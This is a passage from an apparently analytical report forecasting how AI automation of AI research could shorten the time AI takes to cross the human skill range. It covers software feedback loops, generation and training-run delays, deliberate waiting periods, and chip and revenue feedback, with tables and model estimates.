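Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), doubt that a software loop would last long even if it started. They think an explosion would be about as likely as not if progress needed only researchers' effort, but they expect progress to also need experimental data, and therefore more chips. Among the several software fields they compare, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing three- to fourfold a year. They take this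 as a sign that the compute mattered, but the comparison does not show how far labour could replace it.

US manufacturing offers a rough guide to how hard it is to replace one input with another. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there at 0.7. By one calculation, if the same value held for AI research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

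In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an elasticity of about this size limits software progress to about six times today's speed. To see roughly how the loop would end, suppose β = 1.01 and progress jumps straight to that limit, so more labour can't raise it further. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, and is back to its old speed after 0.77 OOM. The first OOM still takes 0.8 years instead of 1.2.

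Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and cannot rule out a value of 1 or more, which would make an explosion possible. They also point out that software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without causing any dramatic acceleration. But those tools automated only part of the research work, and automating a share below 1/r would not sustain acceleration even if r were well above 1.

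The manufacturing figure also implies, implausibly, that researchers with almost no compute could make a good fraction of today's AI progress. The formula behind it treats labour and compute alike, so if unlimited labour can speed up progress only about sixfold, the same is roughly true of unlimited compute. This objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less than raw compute.

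The loop could also run out of things that AI is good at improving. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that runs two algorithms, each of which initially uses half the compute. If AI can improve only one of them, even a perfect version of that one can only double overall efficiency, a gain of 0.3 OOM. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

METR found some evidence of this when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. However, a single well-studied program may have fewer improvements left to find than a company's whole software stack.

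Others expect the loop to improve software much further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching its effective limits. Even if that much improvement is possible, AI researchers might need more chips to achieve it.

Even 1 OOM is a substantial distance across the human range. It is a third of the working width of 3 OOMs, though under Davidson's wider bounds it could be anywhere from an eighth of the range to all of it. On the ECI scale, 1 OOM is 15 points, about the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At the earlier rates of 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, it would take a system from the level of a median employee at a leading AI company to somewhere between the top 1.4% and the top 0.4% of the field, still well short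 of the best few researchers.

At 0.80 OOM a year, a loop that delivered 1 OOM instantly and then stopped would cut a 3-OOM crossing from 3.7 years to 2.5. The saving depends on when the loop starts. Erdil and Barnett consider AI that can do a researcher's whole job, including running long projects and coordinating with other people. If AI can do all of that only once it matches the best researchers, the extra OOM comes after the crossing has ended, and any time saved during the crossing has to come from partial automation.

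## Hyperbolic growth and the time each AI generation takes

The self-sustaining path with λ = 1.40 reaches infinity after 1.4 years because its equation lets each improvement help with the next one immediately. But a company has to build an improvement into a working AI system before it can speed up research. Unless this delay shrinks towards zero, growth can't become infinite at any finite date. The delay has much less effect on how long AI takes to cross the human range, as long as several new systems arrive during that time.

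### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A be effective compute or some other measure of AI capability. The table shows three ways A could grow from a starting value of 2, each of which doubles A in the first year.

| Growth | Equation | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.69 A | 4 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
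| Super-exponential but not hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.69 A ln A | 4 | 7.1 | 13 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.25 A<sup>2</sup> | 4 | 8 | 40 | Infinite | – | – |

With exponential growth, every doubling takes a year. On the hyperbolic path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many happen within two years. In the middle row, the exponent doubles every year, so A goes from 2<sup>1</sup> to 2<sup>2</sup>, 2<sup>4</sup>, 2<sup>8</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup>. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is still finite on every date.

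Most models of AI research make dA/dt proportional to a power of A. In those models, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord uses dA/dt = A ln A to show that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity. This integral is finite for f(A) = A<sup>2</sup>, but for f(A) = A ln A it grows as ln(ln A), extremely slowly but without limit.

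The equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they pick up ideas from one another. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since growth could easily be slower than this if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find.

A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a hyperbola. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, A would be about e<sup>0.05t²</sup> after t months, which is finite for every t. A formula that does reach infinity may also stop fitting the data long before it gets there. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hyperbola that three researchers fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but that date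 has passed and the population is still finite.

### Improvement one generation at a time

Ord's discrete model treats AI progress as a series of generations, each of which helps to build the next. If A<sub>n</sub> is capability after n trips round the feedback loop, then

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>).

Trip n takes a generation time T<sub>n</sub>, so generation n arrives after T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub> years.

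If every generation takes a year, only ten arrive in ten years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after ten years, however large the additions are. Even f(A) = A<sup>2</sup>, which gives a hyperbola when growth is continuous, takes A from 2 to 6, 42 and then 1,806 in three years but never makes it infinite.

For A to become infinite at a finite date, infinitely many generations have to arrive before then. Ord proves that this requires two things, which together are enough:

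- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Generation times that shrink towards zero can still fail the first condition. If generation n takes 1/n years, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If it takes 1/2<sup>n</sup> years, the total is one year. Bigger improvements cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. With generation times of 1/n years, A stays finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it by 2<sup>A</sup>. With slightly shorter times of 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, A becomes infinite after about a century even if generation n adds only 1/n.

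Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose computer chips double in speed in two years, and AI systems running on those chips take over the work of improving them. The AI systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if chips do not double in speed with each one. If generation n is n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite, although 82 generations would arrive in the first ten years.

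Real chips cannot follow Solomonoff's schedule for long, because each new generation needs more money and labour than the last, and factories take time to produce it. If no generation can take less than three months, then after the first 3.5 years chip speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 1.2 OOMs a year. This limit removes the singularity, but the growth rate is still eight times what it was at the start.

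A minimum generation time matters less for a crossing of 3 OOMs, which is about ten doublings. Without feedback, ten doublings take 20 years. Solomonoff's schedule cuts this to 4.0 years, and a minimum of three months raises it to only 5.3 years. Even with a minimum of a year, the crossing takes 11 years, just over half the time without feedback.

Models with continuous growth and a fixed delay give similar results. When Li and colleagues add a delay of any fixed length to the research equation that Chan and colleagues use, growth no longer reaches infinity in finite time. If returns to research are 1.39, the number of orders of magnitude gained eventually rises by about 39% in each delay period, so growth is still super-exponential.

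*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how the time each AI generation takes limits growth. Suppose a gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.4 times as large one generation later, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If a generation takes six months, the gain can at most roughly double in a year, since 1.4<sup>2</sup> is about 2. More researchers and chips can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter generation time or stronger feedback can raise it.

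### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation improves capability by a constant percentage, an explosion might go through four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at their own pace.
2. AI shortens generation times, so growth speeds up and is super-exponential for a while.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster rate.
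4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth fades.

AI could reach the top of the human range in any of these phases. Growth does not have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. As Ord points out, if AI made progress ten times as fast from now on, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the current rate. Crossing the human range would then take less than four months instead of three years.

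The ceiling could come from the limits of current chips, neural networks or the available training data, not just the limits of intelligence. How much it slows the crossing depends on how gradually growth fades. In a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to A, so a ceiling 1 OOM above the human range cuts the growth rate at the top of the human range by just 10%. This adds about two and a half weeks to a three-year crossing.

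In Burtsev's example, growth slows much earlier. Capability is on a logarithmic scale, like OOMs, and direct progress, meaning progress without AI help, is proportional to the square of the distance left to the ceiling. Four-fifths of the way there, direct progress is at 4% of its starting speed. If the top of the human range were that close to the ceiling, feedback might offset only part of the slowdown.

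### How many generations fit inside the human range

The top of the human range is a finite level of skill, so how quickly AI reaches it depends more on the number of generations needed than on whether the conditions for infinite growth are met.

Suppose that one new model takes a company from the bottom of the range to the top. Until that model is finished, the company uses the old one, which is at the bottom. The old model helps no more at the end of the crossing than at the start, so growth stays at 1 OOM a year and the crossing takes three years. The new model could speed up research enormously, but only after the crossing is over.

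Suppose that five new models each cover an equal share of the range, and that each model after the first benefits from the one before it. In the earlier example where growth rises steadily from 1 to 5.5 OOMs a year, the five models take 7.2, 3.8, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.6 months, or 1.4 years in total. The table gives the crossing time for other numbers of models.

| New models across 3 OOMs | Growth rises towards 2 OOMs a year | Growth rises towards 5.5 OOMs a year |
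|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Continuous improvement | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

Two model generations save more than half as much time as continuous feedback would, and five save over 80% as much. Further generations make little difference.

If companies cannot shorten their generations, each new model has to cover more of the range. With a fixed generation time of six months, the third new model arrives after 1.5 years and has covered 2.9 of the 3 OOMs. This company crosses the range less than half a year later than it would with continuous improvement.

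The number of models in a real crossing depends on what counts as a new generation. With jumps as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, crossing the range would take two or three models. But companies also release smaller updates, and with steps like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, about 0.07 orders of magnitude, it would take about 45 releases. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, including those for initial training and later reinforcement learning.

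### Training runs and the cost of starting again

A company that trains each generation from scratch cannot make generations shorter than its training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend they would reach about nine months in 2027, and runs longer than that would probably not be worthwhile.

The limit comes from a trade-off. To have a model ready by a given date, a company can start early and train for longer, or start later with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as good for their price. Then

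g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 a year, and 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Faster software progress shortens the best length for a training run. If algorithms progressed three times as fast, in OOMs a year, the best length would be 3.3 months, and if they progressed ten times as fast, it would be about one month. A company that speeds up its research therefore has a reason to shorten its training runs. But halving a run's length on the same chips halves its training compute, a loss of 0.3 OOM. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reversing that trend would sacrifice a significant amount of compute.

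Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats months-long training runs as a major obstacle to an explosion, but proposes that companies could use better algorithms to keep shortening them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much software progress this would use up. Its rough central guess is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which a company can achieve by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten the run instead of making the model more capable. Doubling the speed of the cycle then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration continues but takes about 20% longer.

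If this applied across the whole human range and growth started at 1 OOM a year, a crossing of 3 OOMs would take 1.6 years without retraining and 2.0 years with it. Retraining makes the most difference where feedback is strongest. In Forethought's most aggressive case, research becomes twice as fast after one doubling of efficiency without retraining and after two doublings with it, so the crossing takes 0.4 years without retraining and 0.9 years with it.

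The calculation assumes that research stops while a model trains. Companies do both at once, so this overstates the delay. The calculation also assumes that more chips can always make a training run shorter. If they cannot, Forethought accepts that retraining could slow acceleration much more.

Forethought's spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just automated all AI research and algorithmic efficiency is doubling roughly once a month. It calculates how long software takes to become infinitely efficient if the first training run takes either 100 or 30 days.

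| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run 30 days | First run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Some of the slowdown occurs because retraining uses half of the compute. Halving the compute left for research would by itself roughly double the time. However, in the model, training is a single continuous run, so the model may underestimate the delay for a company that restarts training from scratch.

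The 100-day case applies if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have a reason to shorten their runs. But AI crosses the human range more gradually. Research speeds up while AI still does only part of it, so companies can shorten their runs along the way. The 20% estimate is therefore probably closer for most of the range.

### Faster loops and deliberate delays

Companies can improve an AI model without retraining it from scratch, by continuing to train it, reducing the cost of running it, or giving it better instructions and tools. Forethought leaves these faster methods out of its retraining estimates and thinks they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion if they produce large gains.

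Ord lists feedback loops of very different lengths. Developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, while changing the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

Fast loops can still shorten the crossing a great deal. Suppose one new model spans the range, and further training and better tools improve the old model by 1 OOM before stalling. If growth again follows the steady rise towards 5.5 OOMs a year, it reaches 2.5 OOMs a year after the first OOM and stays there. The crossing then takes 1.4 years instead of three, about the same as with five new models. However, nobody has shown that these methods can deliver a full OOM of research ability without a new model.

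A company can also make its generations longer on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a legal speed limit on AI improving AI. He suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer wait would add about two months to the time until an AI matches the best human researchers, and the 14-day wait would add about two weeks. Both figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers even incremental improvements.

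The delays are short because research continues with the latest model whose wait has ended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations of Claude remain once AI is improving itself. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add 84 days. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days, using the same AI Futures Project model that Lifland used.

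The total delay can still be longer than a single wait. In the running example, where growth rises steadily from 1 to 5.5 OOMs a year, the crossing takes 1.1 years. If growth depends on the AI of 60 days earlier, the crossing takes 1.4 years. The delay is almost three months because weaker help early on also makes every later model arrive later.

Delaying a training run has less effect if researchers can keep using their newest model in the meantime. Anthropic has postponed its next large run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, although Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

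### Acceleration and the choice of scale

Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on how one measures it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord argues that measures of general AI capability have the same problem, because researchers have not agreed which scale is the natural one.

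The choice of scale can greatly change a constant-rate forecast. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a task rises from 90% to 99% in a year. A forecaster who expects another 9 percentage points a year predicts 99.9% in about five weeks. A forecaster who counts the average number of attempts per failure sees a rise from 10 to 100, expects another tenfold rise over the next year, and predicts 99.9% at the end of it. If the system reaches 99.9% in six months, progress has slowed on the first forecaster's scale and sped up on the second's.

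Whether a quantity becomes infinite on some date depends less on the scale used to measure it. If A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, so switching between them cannot create or remove the singularity. But on some scales, infinity corresponds to an ordinary event. For example, the number of attempts per failure becomes infinite when the success rate reaches 100%. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

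The time that AI help saves does not depend on which scale a forecaster uses, because AI reaches the bottom and top of the human skill range on the same dates with any scale.

More effective compute may also not improve every skill that AI research needs. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. If that happens with choosing good research problems, no amount of effective compute would take AI to the top of the human range until someone found a different way to train it.

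## Whether AI also speeds the growth of computing power

The calculations so far mostly assume that AI does not affect the growth of computing power, which is 0.5 OOM a year in the running example. AI could raise that figure by helping engineers design better chips, speeding up the construction of chip factories and data centres, or earning money that companies spend on more of both. All three usually take longer than a software improvement to affect a training run.

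Suppose AI starts helping with hardware when it enters the human range, and after some delay the growth of computing power doubles from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year. The table shows how many months this would save on a 3-OOM crossing. The crossing takes 3 years without feedback, 2.1 years if software feedback raises growth steadily to 2 OOMs a year, and 1.1 years if it raises growth steadily to 5.5 OOMs a year.

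| Delay before computing power grows faster | Saved from 3 years | Saved from 2.1 years | Saved from 1.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 4.7 months | 1.0 month |
| 1 year | 8 months | 3.0 months | 0.2 months |
| 2 years | 4 months | 0.2 months | None |
| 3 years | None | None | None |

Hardware feedback matters most when software feedback is weak, because with strong software feedback, AI reaches the top of the human range before the extra chips arrive.

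### Better chip designs

A chip that does more calculations for the same money or electricity allows larger training runs, more experiments and more AI workers. AI already helps design chips. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, an AI system that arranges a chip's components has done more of the layout in each new generation of Google's AI chips. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes uses at five stages, including verifying finished designs. But Tom's Hardware reports that engineers have adopted AI mainly for narrow, well-structured tasks whose results a computer can reliably score.

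OpenAI says its models helped it and the chip company Broadcom take OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls 18 to 24 months fast for a chip of this kind. It quotes OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, on how engineers start hundreds of AI agents that check and optimise the design overnight, read the logs and adjust the settings.

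It is unclear how much time the agents saved. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months to tape-out, because they start from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Broadcom also brought years of experience in packaging and building such chips.

By that count, tape-out came in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to start large-scale use at the end of 2026. The whole project would therefore take about two and a half years. More than a year of that would go to manufacturing, testing and installation, which faster design work would not shorten.

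Jalapeño also won't train models, because it is for inference (running finished models), according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It can still help training by freeing other chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between inference and research (including training). Moving all the inference to new chips would therefore at most double the computing power available for research, a one-off gain of 0.3 OOM.

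Chip technology also contributes only a small part of the total growth in computing power. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same price, as Epoch AI's earlier estimate has it, they add 0.13 OOM a year. If AI doubled that rate but the first better chips arrived after two years, a three-year crossing of the human range would be only six weeks shorter.

AI can get more out of installed chips much sooner by writing more efficient programs for them. OpenAI says its latest models are doing this for Jalapeño. But these gains count as software progress, so a forecast that also included them under hardware would count them twice.

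### Faster production of chips and data centres

AI could also help companies make more chips of the same design. In the full version of this loop, robots would build and run chip factories, mine the raw materials and make more robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that this loop will start last, because it needs physical work across the whole supply chain and robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI. AI could match the best AI researchers while still being unable to do physical work such as installing factory machines.

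A new advanced chip factory takes two to four years or longer to build, according to Huxiu's article on the AI chip shortage, *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026). If AI crosses the human range in one to three years, a factory it helps to plan at the start would therefore usually open after the crossing has ended. If AI halved a four-year project, the factory would open after two years, but its first chips would still have to be installed in data centres before anyone could train a model on them.

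Existing factories can respond sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, in 2024 and 2025. They could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the logic. Epoch AI found that the same four companies used more than 90% of both in 2025, so extra logic chips would be little use without more memory.

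Data centres have been less of an obstacle to large training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year.

### Revenue that pays for more chips

Extra revenue can increase computing power faster than either kind of engineering can. OpenAI describes a cycle in which better models attract more customers, whose payments fund the next generation of infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so they can use extra revenue to rent more without waiting for a new factory, if chips are available.

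OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share was rising. Doubling a company's share of the world's chips adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to its computing power, but the company cannot keep doubling its share, and its rivals want the same chips.

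Growth in computing power paid for by AI revenue is different from growth caused by AI doing research. Customers pay for help with their own code, documents and questions, and would do so even if AI companies used only human researchers. For example, new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI was contributing little to AI research.

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 already reflects this kind of investment. A forecaster who starts from that rate and then adds an investment loop would count the same money twice. Only the extra revenue that companies earn because AI helped them build better models, or build them sooner, counts as feedback from AI research.

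For example, suppose a company triples its computing power in a year, but would have increased it only 2.5-fold if people alone had built its models. AI's contribution to research then accounts for 0.08 OOM of the 0.48 OOM increase. Nobody can observe the 2.5-fold figure directly, because it depends on how good the models would have been and what customers would have paid for them.

### The chance that each loop sustains acceleration

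Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) covers the period after AI has fully automated the work in a loop. As with software alone, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Its probabilities are very rough and do not account for human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Main delay |
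|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2, from 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% | About three months to train a model |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | Years to build factories |

Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has come with about five doublings of chip performance for the same price. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r for chip technology is about 3. Better chips can also train more capable models, as well as run more copies, and Forethought thinks this might roughly double r, to about 6. It then lowers the estimate to about 4 because the easier improvements come first, and lowers it further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

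In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is about 1 even if the robots never improve. Any improvement in their design raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

When several loops run together, their r values add up. Forethought therefore gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together do.

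Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is also the slowest to start. If chip production takes three years to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, this loop adds only 0.3 OOM during a three-year crossing. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own, and an explosion driven by all three loops starts at about the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024.

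### A model of the connected loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines these loops in one model of the economy. In the model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software lets the same chips run more AI chip designers, and better chips can run more AI software researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

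A simplified version with software research, chip research and the rest of the economy shows how such a condition works. Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in each sector, and suppose that the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Three things follow:

- Effort in software research rises by f<sub>s</sub>%, which eventually raises software efficiency by r<sub>s</sub>f<sub>s</sub>%.
- Effort in chip research rises by f<sub>h</sub>%, which eventually raises chip performance by r<sub>h</sub>f<sub>h</sub>%.
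- Output in the rest of the economy rises by about f<sub>y</sub>%, once businesses have expanded their equipment to match, and spending on chips rises in proportion.

Each of these increases the supply of AI labour again. Growth accelerates if the total increase is larger than the original 1%:

r<sub>s</sub>f<sub>s</sub> + r<sub>h</sub>f<sub>h</sub> + f<sub>y</sub> > 1.

The table gives the share of tasks at which the left side reaches 1, assuming r<sub>s</sub> is 1. The middle column uses Forethought's historical figure of 5 for chip research, and the last column uses the lower figure of 3.

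| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed if chip r is 5 | Share needed if chip r is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 33% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% | 25% |
| All three sectors equally | 14% | 20% |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate the full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, using published estimates of the returns to research. They find that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of tasks in every sector, and that the economy's steady growth rate doubles at 8%. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in final goods production. The ratio is five in the simplified condition with a chip r of 5, but in both cases hardware research matters far more than its size suggests.

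These thresholds are low because the model assumes that tasks combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, so work that only people can do never becomes a hard limit. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the explosion.

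In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The total in the simplified condition is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.3, which is above the threshold. But if the returns to software research are 0.5, the low end of the range that Forethought considers reasonable, the total is 0.8 and growth does not explode.

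The six years also start when software research is fully automated, with AI roughly at the top of the human range, so the simulation describes what could happen after AI has crossed that range. The lower thresholds for partial automation could apply inside the range, but making chips and building factories would still take time.

### Current growth and its limits

The growth of computing power has not sped up recently. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold (0.4 OOM) a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also finds signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

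Training compute for leading models has grown faster than the supply of chips, at 0.7 OOM a year. It can keep doing so only if the largest runs last longer or use a rising share of the world's chips. If its growth falls to 0.4 OOM a year while software adds 0.5, a 3-OOM crossing takes 3.3 years instead of 2.5. Software progress would have to be 1.6 times as fast to make up the difference. That would require a labour uplift of about 2.6 if labour and experiments are equally important.

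According to Epoch AI, the main limit on supply was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory, which it expects to remain scarce through 2027. Advanced logic chips are likely to become a tighter limit over the next few years. Huxiu reports that demand for the most advanced production at TSMC, the main maker of AI logic chips, is about three times capacity. Customers have reserved all of its newest production line until 2028.

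Scarcity also means some of the extra spending pays for higher prices. Huxiu reports that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four largest chip designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with high-bandwidth memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that bought more memory for each chip, but spending growth is still a poor measure of growth in computing power.

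Electricity was the main limit in 2024 and 2025, according to Huxiu, and could be again if chip supply improves. OpenAI's computing power used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. At that rate, it would use 18 gigawatts after two more years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the current electricity use of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

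Capital may be the next limit. Epoch AI compared investment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate. Investment was growing by about 70% a year and cash by 23%, and on those trends investment would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies could then keep investing by borrowing, selling shares or spending their savings. Investors did not expect a sudden stop. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

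If investment growth instead slowed to 23% a year and chip performance for the same price kept improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing capacity would grow by about 0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, roughly half its recent rate. Faster growth in revenue, including revenue from models that AI helped to build, could prevent this slowdown.

AI could still greatly speed the growth of computing power later. It has automated only a small part of chip design and production, and supply might have grown more slowly without its help. But if AI crosses the human range in one or two years, the crossing will depend mostly on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction. Over so short a period, a forecaster has more reason to allow for slower growth in computing power than to add a large boost from AI.

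## What simulations with feedback say about crossing time

The calculations so far change one or two inputs at a time, but forecasters have also built simulations in which AI skill, research labour, software and sometimes computing power all change together. In these simulations, AI help makes progress over the same distance about two to thirteen times as fast. The estimates differ partly because the simulations start at different points, and AI adds little to research at the bottom of the human range but a great deal at the top.

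### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 model, the earliest of these, starts lowest in the range. It covers the progression from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, which Davidson's best guess puts at 4 OOMs of effective compute. At each time step, the model calculates effective compute by multiplying software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do, which affects how fast all three quantities grow in the next step. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows faster.

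AI raises research output only modestly at first. When AI can do a share x of research tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), as in Amdahl's law. With unlimited AI workers, it rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup>, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds. The factor is 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

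Including AI automation in the simulation cuts the best-guess crossing time from about 12 years to about 5. Average growth rises from 0.33 to 0.8 OOM a year, but much of the acceleration comes at the end. In the median simulation results, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years (0.13 OOM a year) five years before full automation, every 1.2 years (0.25 OOM a year) two years before, and every 0.2 years (1.5 OOM a year) one year before.

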